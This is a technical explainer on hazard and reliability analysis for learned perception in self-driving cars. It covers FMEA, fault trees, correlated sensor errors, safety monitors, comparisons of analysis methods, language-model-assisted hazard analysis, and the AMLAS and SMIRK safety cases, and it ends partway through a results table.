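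The team's results do not support its conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second if other conditions closely match its training. The drone succeeded in all 20 runs in still air, but that is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. Even in still air, it flew closer to the tree than the team's minimum distance of 0.25 metres, which the team had itself identified as a hazard. The team then added stronger winds and a penalty for flying too close to the training, but did not publish the results, so it is unclear whether the analysis made the drone any safer.

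## Failure modes, fault trees and dependent errors

HAZOP and STPA help the example car's team work out how its detector could endanger a pedestrian, but not how often it will. The team needs probabilities to compare the design with the target of 1.2 missed pedestrians in 10,000 emergency conflicts (see "What counts as acceptably safe"). Engineers traditionally rank failures with FMEA and combine their probabilities in fault trees. Both methods still help with a learned detector, up to the step where the team must enter its failure rate.

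### FMEA for a learned component

An FMEA of a brake lists its parts and how they fail, such as a hose that leaks or a pad that wears thin, but a neural network has no parts that wear out. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) points out that a network can have faults specific to machine learning, in its structure, learning algorithm or training set, but these all lead to the same failure, an incorrect output for some input. An FMEA of the trained network would therefore have very few entries.

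In *Introducing The ML FMEA* (2025), Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues analyse how developers produce a model. Most of them work at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics. They adapted the "process FMEA", which factories use to list what can go wrong at each step of a production line. Their version lists typical failures and remedies for eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the road. For example, if data collection is slow, a model can end up trained on data from the wrong season. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also covers failures of software tools and organisations, such as weak control over changes.

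A few rows for the example car might read as follows.

| Stage | Failure mode | Effect on the car | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Nearly all images date from summer | Misses people in dark winter coats | Set a minimum number of images for each season |
| Labels | Annotators mark people on scooters as vehicles | Expects them to keep to their lane | Have a second annotator check a sample |
| Training | Network relies on crossing stripes to find people | Misses people who cross elsewhere | Test on streets without crossings |
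| Model output | Misses the same person in frame after frame | Does not brake | Radar can trigger the brakes |
| Deployment | Camera update changes the contrast of the images | Misses people it used to detect | Test on the new images, and keep the old version ready |

To decide which row to deal with first, the team scores each one from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect in time, then multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number. If the summer images score 10, 6 and 7 (420) and the camera update scores 10, 3 and 4 (120), the team deals with the images first.

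The occurrence score has little basis for a learned detector. A trained network always gives the same output for the same picture, as Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. The only randomness is in which pictures the car encounters, so a miss rate depends on the car's surroundings as well as the detector.

Suppose the example detector misses pedestrians in 5% of frames by day and 15% after dark, and a fifth of encounters happen after dark. The average miss rate is 7%. In December, when half the encounters happen after dark, it rises to 10%, even though the detector is unchanged. The score may not change. On the scale in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), the worst band, "failures inevitable", starts at 5%, so the detector would get the worst score in both cases.

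A follow-up paper, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), introduces new scoring criteria because the traditional ones proved ambiguous for machine learning. It also adds steps for defining the problem and for constructing the correct answers that a model learns from. Clearer criteria should help two teams score the same failure alike, but the teams still need to know the failure rate. The method seems most useful as a development checklist, and the risk priority number as a rough guide to what to fix first.

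### A learned component in a fault tree

An FMEA row describes one failure, whereas a fault tree shows how failures combine. For the example car, the top event is "does not brake for a pedestrian". It happens if the brakes fail, or if the detector and the radar brake both miss the pedestrian. Engineers add the probabilities at an OR gate, which is accurate enough when the probabilities are small. They multiply them at an AND gate, which is correct only if the events are independent.

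In aviation, engineers normally enter only hardware failures into the fault tree, because those have measurable rates. Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, departs from this practice for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A neural network looks for the sign in 12 successive images, and the software confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. Pai enters "failure to confirm the sign" as a basic event with a limit of 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation. If the network misses the sign in 10% of images and the misses are independent, the chance of seven or more misses is about 0.5 in 10,000, a quarter of the limit.

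Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, and concludes that engineers may use the calculation to set requirements but not to verify them. This distinction is sound, but it leaves the 10% figure with little value of its own. A network could miss 10% of images and still fail to find one sign in ten, if it missed those signs in every image. The team must therefore also test the requirement for whole signs, as Pai says. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) relies on independence more heavily. It assumes that detections over time are independent in a fault tree for emergency braking, and notes that other work does the same.

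### Five misses in a row

Suppose the example detector misses a pedestrian in 7% of frames, which is the limit in a published design (see "Evidence for a learned component"), and that five misses in a row leave the car too little time to stop. If the misses are independent, the probability of five in a row is:

0.07 × 0.07 × 0.07 × 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.0000017, or 1.7 in a million

This is about 70 times better than the target. Now suppose that a tenth of the misses have a cause that persists across frames, such as a dark coat against a dark wall, and that this cause hides the pedestrian in all five. The probability becomes:

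0.1 × 0.07 = 0.007, or 0.7%

The other misses add only about one in a million. The resulting probability is about 4,000 times the first and nearly 60 times the target of 1.2 in 10,000. The per-frame miss rate is 7% in both cases, so a reader could not tell them apart from a test report that gave only that rate.

Waiting for more frames doesn't help. With ten frames, the calculation that assumes independence gives a miss probability of about three in a trillion, but the persistent cause still hides 0.7% of pedestrians. To meet the target, the team would have to show that no more than about one miss in 600 persists. Reliability engineers use a similar calculation, the beta-factor model, for identical parts that can fail together. Beta is the fraction of failures with a shared cause, here a tenth. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, warn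 that such fractions are difficult to estimate because the failures are rare.

Real detectors produce both brief and lasting misses. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) studies objects that a detector misses for a single frame and detects again in the next. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) describes detections at nearby moments as "highly correlated". In *Following the Flow* (2026), the standard detectors' hits and misses came in bursts, although they were detecting small objects with event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full pictures. The one-tenth share in the example is an assumption, and a team would have to measure it for its own detector.

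A long run of misses can also be harmless. *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (2024) describes a real pedestrian whom a detector first found 2.5 seconds before a collision would have occurred. A car travelling at 50 km/h would still be about 35 metres away and could stop in time.

A fault tree can account for this if its events are patterns of errors instead of single errors. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) builds such a tree, with events such as a pattern of missed detections combined with a pattern of underestimated speeds. *The missing link* (2021) also describes errors as patterns, and leaves harmless ones out of the safety argument. The team then has to count patterns by encounter instead of by frame. A thousand encounters of 30 frames each provide 30,000 frames, but only 1,000 chances to observe a lasting miss. If 0.7% of encounters contain one, the team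 would expect to find seven.

### Redundant sensors and similar training data

Engineers can make the same mistake when they multiply miss rates across sensors. Werling and colleagues describe the safety framework for BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver watching the road. In one of their illustrative examples, a car has a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The car brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor misses no pedestrians, another misses one and the third misses two. To allow for the small sample, the calculation adds one to each sensor's misses and two to the encounters, which gives miss rates of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002.

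If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. Engineers who tested only the complete car would need about 100,000 failure-free stops to support that figure, so the calculation reduces the data needed by a factor of 100.

The whole saving depends on the sensors failing independently, which the 1,000 encounters can't establish. If one encounter in 10,000 involves something that defeats two sensors at once, the probability of failure rises tenfold, to about 1.1 in 10,000. The team would probably not notice, because there is a 90% chance that 1,000 encounters would include no such case.

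Werling and colleagues give examples of such causes. Radar and lidar software can both struggle to distinguish a stationary object from its background, so both may miss a stopped car. Networks can also share a weakness because they learned from similar data. If two camera networks were trained on images with hardly any wheelchair users, the second adds little protection for wheelchair users. In the BMW framework's example, engineers train the radar, lidar and camera networks on independent datasets to make simultaneous failures less likely. This would help less if all the datasets were collected in the same cities during the same summer.

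Few studies have measured how often such errors coincide. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) tested networks on three-dimensional digits seen from different directions, and concluded that engineers cannot assume the networks' errors are independent, even when the networks use different sources of data. It cautions that the result does not carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ much more from one another.

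Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that earlier studies of those three sensors had paid little attention to faults that occur together. They released software with 94 routines for adding faults to recorded sensor data. A team could use it to find which combinations prevent its car from sensing its surroundings, but would still need road data to learn how often those combinations occur. The paper's examples illustrate the faults but do not measure error rates.

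In traditional safety engineering, using diverse components reduces how much any one of them must be trusted. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019), in *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance*, wrote that nobody yet knew whether this was practicable for machine learning. The evidence on correlated errors since then is too thin to settle whether it is. A team should treat the product of its sensors' separate miss rates as a best-case estimate of their combined miss rate until it has measured those sensors together.

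### Modelling what the errors share

The simplest remedy is to measure error rates separately for different circumstances. Suppose all the example detector's lasting misses happen after dark, when a fifth of encounters occur. The car then misses 3.5% of pedestrians after dark and hardly any by day. The team can now see that slowing to 30 km/h after dark would not be enough. On the earlier figures, it would raise the allowed miss rate only from 1.2 to 6 in 10,000, still far below 3.5%. The car therefore needs a better way to detect people at night, or has to stay off the road at night.

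This approach requires enough complete encounters in each group. If the team splits its data by light, rain, clothing, type of street and whether something partly hides the pedestrian, with two options for each, it has 32 groups to fill. The approach also deals only with causes the team has thought of. The low figure for daylight still assumes that daytime misses are independent, but a hedge can hide a child at noon and cause misses in several consecutive frames.

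A Bayesian network organises these rates in a diagram. Each box represents something uncertain, such as rain or detection distance, and has arrows to the boxes it influences. Each box's probabilities depend on the boxes that point to it. Werling and colleagues give the example of rain, which both shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery.

For the example car, suppose it rains during a tenth of the driving. The car detects pedestrians late in 1% of dry encounters and 10% of wet ones, and the road is slippery in 1% of dry encounters and 50% of wet ones. The averages are 1.9% and 5.9%, and multiplying them gives 0.11% for both problems at once. With rain as a shared cause, the figure is 0.51%, more than four times as high:

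0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.0051

Engineers have to decide which arrows to draw, and a poorly designed experiment can mislead them. Werling and colleagues demonstrate this with artificial data, for which they know the right answer. They vary four factors that might affect how far away a sensor detects a stopped car. When they change one factor at a time over 100 runs, they vary the stopped car's angle only at low speed, where it has no effect, so the angle appears not to matter. Testing all combinations in 96 runs shows that it does.

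A Bayesian network also requires several kinds of data. Cars already on the road can supply the frequency of rain or of stopped vehicles, but not the performance of new sensors. Engineers have to measure that with a development fleet and, for rare situations, on a test track. Where data is missing, experts may estimate the probabilities. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) converts a fault tree for automated parking into a network that updates the confidence assigned to the pedestrian detector as light and weather change. Experts fill in most of the initial probability tables, and simulation or operating data can refine them.

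Their conversion still multiplies the probabilities at an AND gate, so it repeats the fault tree's error unless the analyst adds the shared cause. Learning rules from simulation can also introduce errors. One rule they derived this way allows the car to drive fast in heavy rain only if visibility is below about 2.6 km. This looks like a quirk of the simulated data, and an engineer who knows how cameras work should reject the rule.

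A bow-tie diagram is easier to draw. It puts the hazard in the middle, the causes on the left, as in a fault tree, and the possible outcomes on the right. Barriers on each side are measures that prevent the hazard or limit the harm. For the example car, the hazard is failing to brake for a pedestrian in its path. Low sun and dark clothing are causes on the left, and the pedestrian jumping clear is a barrier on the right.

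A team can draw this diagram without data, but to calculate with it, the team needs to know how often each barrier works when the earlier ones have failed, because rain, for example, may weaken barriers on both sides. For early development, Werling and colleagues recommend combining fault trees with event trees, which trace outcomes. They find the combination too crude later because it treats every event as either happening or not. A car that brakes late hits the pedestrian more slowly than one that never brakes, but the diagram counts both as the same failure.

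### A monitor that fails for different reasons

Besides modelling shared causes of failure, engineers can add a safety monitor, a separate and usually simpler component that is unlikely to fail from the same causes as the learned one. The monitor checks the learned component while the car is driving and can override it. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) lists other names for it, including "safety kernel" and "safety bag".

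In the BMW framework's example, the main channel handles comfortable driving, and three separate channels check whether the car is keeping a safe distance from obstacles. If the main channel does not react enough and at least two of the other three request emergency braking, the car brakes. The distance checks and the vote are simple enough for engineers to verify with conventional methods. But neural networks track the obstacles in all three channels, so the checks can still receive wrong information.

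The example car's radar brake differs more from the detector it backs up. It follows fixed rules, so gaps in the training images do not affect it, and radar depends little on light. It should catch many of the people in dark coats whom the camera misses at night. It may do worse with a child beside a parked lorry, who is hard for both the radar and the camera to pick out.

If the radar brake catches nine in ten of the lasting misses, the combined rate falls from 0.7% to 0.07%, still nearly six times the target. To meet the target, the radar brake must catch about 98.3% of them. It must achieve this rate on the pedestrians the camera misses, who may also be harder than average for radar to detect. To show this with 95% confidence, the team would need about 174 such cases with no radar failures. Because lasting misses occur in 0.7% of encounters, the team would have to record roughly 25,000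 encounters.

A monitor that can brake on its own adds false alarms, but requiring the camera and the radar to agree would let either one block a necessary stop. Voting among three channels is a compromise in which no single channel can trigger or prevent braking. Even with voting, ISO 26262 allows engineers to lower a channel's integrity level only if that channel meets the safety requirement by itself. Werling and colleagues conclude that channels with uncertain perception don't meet this condition.

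Other monitors check for unfamiliar inputs instead of looking for pedestrians (see "Evidence for a learned component"). Whatever a monitor checks, it usually acts through the same brakes as the planner. On an icy street, the radar brake may detect the woman in time and still fail to stop the car.

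## Choosing a method and judging the result

The example car's failure to detect the pedestrian appears in all four analyses, as a "no" deviation in the HAZOP table, part of a loss scenario in STPA, a row in the FMEA and an event in the fault tree. Few teams have time to apply every method in full, so they need to know what each is good for and how far to trust the result.

### Matching the method to the question

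| Method | Question it suits | Design stage | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | Which commands, from software or people, would be unsafe? | First concept, before the main design decisions | Moderate |
| HAZOP | How could the information passing between components be wrong? | Once engineers have described the flows | High with a full team, moderate with one or two analysts |
| FMEA | What happens if this part or development step fails? | Once engineers know the parts or steps | Moderate, rising with the number of parts |
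| Fault tree | How often will causes combine to produce this event? | Once failure rates are available | Low for the diagram, high for the data |

A full HAZOP takes a lot of effort because it usually needs five or six analysts and a leader, according to *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017). The rating for STPA is based on *Hazard Analysis Using STPA*, in which Sulaman tried the method on a collision avoidance system and judged the effort moderate.

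Teams combine the methods by using the output of one as the starting point for the next. For the example car, STPA produces the entry "planner does not brake when a woman steps out". The team then uses HAZOP guidewords to find ways the world model could be wrong at that moment, such as the detector registering her late. An FMEA of the development process traces some late detections to training images from a single summer. A fault tree covers the detector and the radar brake failing together. A team with little money could draw the control structure, apply the three whole-vehicle prompts, and use HAZOP only on the flows that feed the brake command.

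### What the comparisons found

Sulaman and colleagues summarise two studies that support Leveson's claim that STPA finds every cause other techniques do, and more. In one, Ishimatsu and colleagues applied STPA to a Japanese cargo spacecraft and found every cause in the fault trees used to certify it, as well as others in software and system design. In the other, Fleming and colleagues studied a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans, and derived 19 safety requirements missing from the official analysis. But Sulaman and colleagues point out that people who had helped develop STPA carried out the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA.

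Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA and FMEA on a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. One of them had already analysed the system with STPA. A second, who had not looked at those results, applied FMEA using the same documents and took about as long. The STPA analyst listed 22 hazards and the FMEA analyst 21.

The paper counts 13 hazards as common to both lists, 9 as unique to STPA and 8 as unique to FMEA, but its matching table shows 11 STPA hazards with no FMEA counterpart. The figures differ because two STPA hazards each match two FMEA entries. The merged list therefore has 30 hazards, of which the STPA analyst found 22 and the FMEA analyst 19.

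The eight hazards missing from the STPA list count against Leveson's claim. One of them, a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, tied for the highest risk priority number in the FMEA, at 80 out of a possible 125. But one analyst's oversight doesn't prove that STPA can't reveal the hazard. The STPA analyst did better on causes, and described late and corrupted signals in more detail. Neither analyst found a hazard that involved human error.

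The total number of hazards is unknown, but the overlap between the two analysts' lists gives a rough estimate. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Here it gives 22 × 19 ÷ 11 = 38 hazards, 8 of which both analysts missed. This assumes that the two searches were independent. The true number is higher if both analysts mainly found the obvious hazards, and lower if their methods led them to look in different places.

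Because each method had only one analyst, differences between the methods' results may partly reflect differences between the analysts. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of experience in industry, while the STPA analyst had five years in research and had learned the method from publications and a course. Each then rated the ease and usefulness of the method they had used, a weakness similar to that of DeepSTPA's self-comparison.

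Sun, Li and Zio (2021), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, judged four methods for automatic emergency braking using a model of why people accept and use new technology, and discussed how to combine the methods. FRAM, the functional resonance analysis method, is for studying how ordinary variations in linked activities can add up to an accident. The comparison is useful to a manager who wants to know which method engineers will adopt, but acceptance is a poor guide to how many real hazards the engineers will find.

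### Repeatability and industrial practice

A second team analysing the example car with the same method would probably produce a different list. Sulaman and colleagues consider this highly likely for any two analysts who start from the same information. Siddique (*The Competence Shadow*, 2026) expects five experienced engineers to draw five different fault trees of one system, and regards their disagreement as legitimate because their experience differs.

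Few studies have measured the disagreement. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two safety engineers independently review each of 3,000 hazard assessments from car projects, and the two agreed on about 90% of the annotations. But they had trained together and were checking hazards someone else had written down. They might have agreed much less if each had had to identify the hazards alone. Sulaman and colleagues suggest a better test, in which several teams of three or four analysts try each method. The example car's team could run a small version by having two people analyse the same scenario separately and counting the entries they share.

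In industry, analysts often can't see the whole system. For *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving* (2023), Nouri, Berger and Törner interviewed 14 automotive safety experts with an average of 12 years of safety experience. Two of the three researchers work at Volvo Cars. Twelve of the experts said car makers and suppliers do not fully share technical details. Eleven said a supplier should analyze only the subsystem it is responsible for.

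STPA is hard to apply under those conditions because the analyst needs a diagram of the whole control structure. ISO 21448 and an earlier UN regulation on automated driving recommend the method, but Nouri and colleagues found no guidance on dividing the analysis between companies. They propose that each supplier analyse its own subsystem and treat the rest as black boxes. They also cite work that found STPA effective for whole systems but recommended methods such as FMEA for the details. In China, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2023) use STPA at the level of the whole vehicle for the car maker BYD in *Research on Functional Safety Design for Passenger Vehicles Based on STPA*.

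Treating components as closed boxes protects trade secrets but can hide the most dangerous interactions. A supplier that analysed only the classifier in the Tempe accident might have thought its changes of class were minor, because it would not have known what the tracker did after each one. The maker of the example car would need to tell its detector supplier what the planner does with each kind of error, even if it keeps the planner's code secret.

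### Hazard analysis by language models

Researchers began testing language models for hazard analysis in 2023. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) had an analyst explore possible causes of hazards by chatting with a model. According to Siddique, 64% of the responses contained useful information.

In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT for STPA of emergency braking and of a system that manages electricity demand. They compared the unsafe control actions it listed with lists that human experts had published. When they asked for the whole analysis at once, ChatGPT missed some of the experts' entries. When they took it through the steps one by one, it produced all of them and more. It did best when experts reviewed each answer before asking the next question. A prompt that set out the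 parts of an unsafe control action raised the share of correct answers by 9 percentage points compared with a plain question, but produced 1.5 fewer correct entries per command than a general-purpose prompt.

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes giving language models the repetitive parts of STPA, which might reduce engineers' mental workload and make the results more consistent. The models' output still needs checking, since Siddique cites a study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions GPT-4 generated. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and FRAM without human help, and found weaknesses in both models' analyses. ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive and followed the instructions more closely.

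The share of correct entries does not show how many hazards a model missed or whether its worksheet as a whole makes sense. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same diagram of a chemical process and compared their worksheets with one by experts. All four scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' text, yet only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. The worksheets read like a proper HAZOP, so a reviewer who skimmed them could easily have taken them for competent work. The safeguards the models proposed were also mostly procedures for staff to follow. The models tested, which included GPT-4o, are now old.

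Wu and colleagues tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, on the car assessments. Every case involved the same malfunction, unintended drive force, in different traffic situations. The models nearly always identified who was at risk. They did much worse at describing how the hazardous event would unfold, where the best score for agreement with the experts was 0.2 out of 1. Wu and colleagues blame missing context, such as bends, slippery roads and poor visibility. The benchmark may be partly responsible, since in one published example the experts' answer mentions a downhill road but the printed scenario does not.

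The models also rated risks poorly. Their best score for assigning the integrity level (ASIL) was 0.261 out of 1, on a measure that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. A few fixed rules scored 0.171, better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. The most dangerous error was to rate a case as needing no special safety measures when the experts had assigned it an integrity level. The models made this error in 14.9% of such cases, and in 41% when the prompt asked them to write out their reasoning first.

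Many of the errors came from rating controllability. In one case, a car was already slowing down with a vulnerable road user 33 metres ahead. The experts thought a driver could easily avoid the collision and chose ASIL B, but the model output D. This difficulty would mostly disappear for the example car, which has no driver.

Models do better when they can read the answer off a drawing. In *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, a model identified signals and sorted components from automotive diagrams with 92% accuracy, but its scores for severity, occurrence and detection were 70% to 90% accurate. The risk priority number depends on all three scores, and if their errors were independent, all three would be right in 34% to 73% of rows.

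*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), a review of such tools, found that researchers had tested many of them on only a few examples and had too little evidence that the results were repeatable or useful to experts. For now, the example car's team could reasonably let a model suggest entries, but the team should assign the risk ratings itself.

The order of work may matter as much as the model. Siddique argues that engineers who start from a model's draft spend too much of their effort checking what it contains and too little looking for what it omits. He estimates that checking takes 60% to 70% of their effort, but his theory has not been tested with safety engineers. The best support he cites is an experiment from another field, in which 758 consultants took part and AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. His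 remedy is easy to adopt. Either engineers write their own list first and then ask the model for gaps, or people and the model work separately and a lead analyst merges the results.

### Applying STPA to the analysis tool

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) treat the tool itself as a system that can cause harm. The controllers in their diagram include the language model, the software that checks its output, and the engineer who can override those checks. The unsafe control actions include sending out a report that still contains known errors. From these they derived 29 rules for the tool, such as logging every request to the model. The software also creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, so the model can't skip one unnoticed.

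The rules were tested on 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing a safety standard. Adding the 21 rules about the content of the analysis raised the share of requests the tool handled fully safely from 10% to 80%. The evidence for the other eight rules, which govern matters such as logging, is weaker because the two strong models that identified all eight when analysing the tool had already been given those rules in their instructions.

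The length of the analysis depended heavily on the model. On three conventional systems, the average number of unsafe control actions listed ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. Repeat runs with the same model mostly gave similar totals, but two lists of the same length can contain different entries. Tetteh and colleagues did not check the entries against an expert list, so Claude Sonnet 4 may have been more thorough or just more verbose.

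### Signs of a weak analysis

A reviewer can't tell from a table's length whether it is any good, but can look for these signs.

| Sign | Weak entry for the example car | Better entry |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards worded as component faults | "Camera failure" | "Car does not brake with a person in its path" |
| No entry without a failure | Every cause is a broken part or a lost signal | "Low sun hides a pedestrian from a working camera" |
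| Requirements that nobody can test | "Car responds to pedestrians in good time" | "Firm braking starts within 0.8 seconds of her stepping out" |
| No changes to the design | "Existing measures are sufficient" in every row | "Added a radar brake that works without the camera" |
| No link to incidents | No row covers a published accident | "Car moves with someone underneath, as in San Francisco" |

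Published analyses show some of these signs too. The STPA list in Sulaman and colleagues' comparison includes "System dysfunction due to failure of object detection system", which describes a component failure but not the danger it poses to people. Sulaman and colleagues also left out the FMEA step in which analysts propose remedies. That was reasonable in a study of methods, but on a real project, an analysis without this step would not make the car any safer.

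Software can do some of the checking. Tetteh and colleagues' tool rejects requirements that contain vague words such as "adequate" or "timely". Qi and colleagues list five things that every unsafe control action must state: who gives the command, which command, how it is unsafe, in what situation, and which hazard it leads to. A reviewer can quickly find entries that lack one of them.

A fluent writer, human or machine, can follow all these wording rules with invented hazards. The last two signs in the table are harder to disguise. A reviewer can use the accidents in Tempe and San Francisco to ask which rows of the analysis cover a pedestrian whom the software keeps reclassifying and a car that starts moving again after a collision. The reviewer can then pick several serious hazards and ask what the engineers changed because of them. If the engineers can't show any change, they probably did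 the analysis after settling the design.

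## Evidence for a learned component

The example car's team uses hazard analysis to set requirements for the pedestrian detector, such as how soon it must detect a woman who steps out. To show that a learned detector meets these requirements, the team needs test results and evidence about its training images and training process. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a six-stage process for collecting this evidence.

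### The six stages of AMLAS

Each stage produces documents and results for the safety case. For the example car, they might look like this.

| Stage | What the team does | Evidence it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Gives the detector its share of the car's safety requirements | Limit of 12 missed pedestrians in 10,000 emergency conflicts |
| Requirements | Turns that limit into something developers can measure | Limit on runs of five missed frames, in every kind of weather the car may drive in, with an expert review |
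| Data | Specifies, collects and checks the images | Counts of images by light, weather and type of pedestrian, and checks of the labels |
| Learning | Trains several candidate models and picks one | Log of design decisions, results on internal test images |
| Verification | Has independent testers try the model on images its developers never used | Test results, and mathematical proofs where possible |
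| Deployment | Installs the model in the car | Repeat tests on the car's own computer, list of assumptions to monitor |

The limit of 12 assumes that the radar brake catches nine in ten of the detector's misses, which would leave the 1.2 that the target allows. The team will probably repeat some stages. If the detector fails in fog during verification, for instance, the team may have to collect more images and retrain it.

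Paterson and colleagues illustrate the process with a detector for stop signs. The team first decides how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. Dividing that number by the number of signs the car passes in 1,000 miles gives the allowed chance of missing any one sign. The frame rate and the decision software determine how many frames must contain a detection. In the example, the detector must find a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, but the paper does not give the figures that would lead to 95%.

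The detector must also report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames. At 30 camera frames per second, it could report one every four seconds and still comply, so the software that processes its output would have to filter out false signs.

In the second stage, the team replaces these requirements with a measure that developers already use, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are correct and how well its boxes fit the signs. Two models with the same score can differ in how many signs they miss, so Paterson and colleagues expect the team to show that a model with an acceptable score also meets the original requirements. This requires further analysis because one requirement limits position errors to 1.2 metres, while the score measures how far boxes overlap in the picture. A ten-pixel error corresponds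 to a sideways distance eight times as large for a sign 80 metres away as for one 10 metres away.

### Data in place of a specification

The detector has no written specification, so the training images have to supply much of what a specification would. AMLAS requires them to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For the example car, relevant images show streets like those it will drive on and are taken with a similar camera. A complete set covers all the conditions in the car's operational design domain, and a balanced one has enough images of each kind of pedestrian. Accuracy mostly concerns the labels, such as whether annotators drew each box around the whole person.

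Completeness is the hardest to achieve. Paterson and colleagues list six features that could affect the stop-sign detector: rain, fog, glare, general brightness, how much of the sign is hidden, and how badly it is damaged. With three or four levels for each, there are 1,728 combinations, and the developers need images of every combination that can occur. In the example, they have too few images of heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. The evidence for heavy rain then depends on how realistic those images are.

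Merging classes can also make a dataset look more balanced than it is. In the same example, the team has few images of some wildlife warning signs and merges them into one class. This is harmless when the requirement concerns stop signs. But if the example car's team merged wheelchair users with other pedestrians, the combined class could look large enough while containing hardly any wheelchair users.

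The team divides its images into three sets. Developers train models on the first and compare them on the second, and only the independent testers use the third, the verification set. They fill it with difficult cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and poor light, so the failure rate on this set is not an estimate of the rate on the road (see "How much testing and driving proves").

A model that passes its tests may still behave differently in the car. Car computers often need a compressed version that stores the network's numbers less precisely, so the team has to repeat the tests on that hardware. Conditions also change after launch. Paterson and colleagues mention a new hazard found while an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer was in use. The tool could identify cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the developers had to revise their hazard analysis.

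### SMIRK, a complete published case

Few companies publish their safety cases. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system, so that they could publish a complete safety case for it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, along with the software and 185 gigabytes of images. They believe their work was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its creators. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

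SMIRK assists drivers on country roads. When its radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the out-of-distribution detector, then checks whether the object resembles the training data, and a few fixed rules reject impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. SMIRK brakes at full force only if the object passes every check, so any one of them can prevent braking.

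Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, although the driver could still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian. They call this ghost braking and rated it as potentially fatal too, and almost impossible for the driver to counteract.

The operational design domain is very small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane rural road, in clear daylight, with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, upright and moving in a straight line at a constant speed. These limits make a full analysis manageable, but they also exclude the case where ghost braking would be most dangerous, when another vehicle is following the car.

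The image set includes all eight human figures in the simulator's catalogue: three women and three men in casual or business clothes, a boy, and a male construction worker. Each figure appears in 616 scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances, for a total of 4,928 scenarios. Another 100 scenarios use a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid and cylinder to represent objects SMIRK should not brake for.

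The whole dataset roughly matches the age and sex of pedestrians killed in Sweden, with the share of women raised for fairness. But Borg and colleagues trained the pedestrian detector on only three of the figures, two men and a woman, and kept the boy, the construction worker and another woman for verification. This is a demanding test of whether the detector can recognise new people, but the balance they report does not apply to the training images.

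### Where SMIRK fell short

Engineers who had not helped to develop the model tested it on the verification images, with these results.

| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian detector alone | With out-of-distribution detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
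| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

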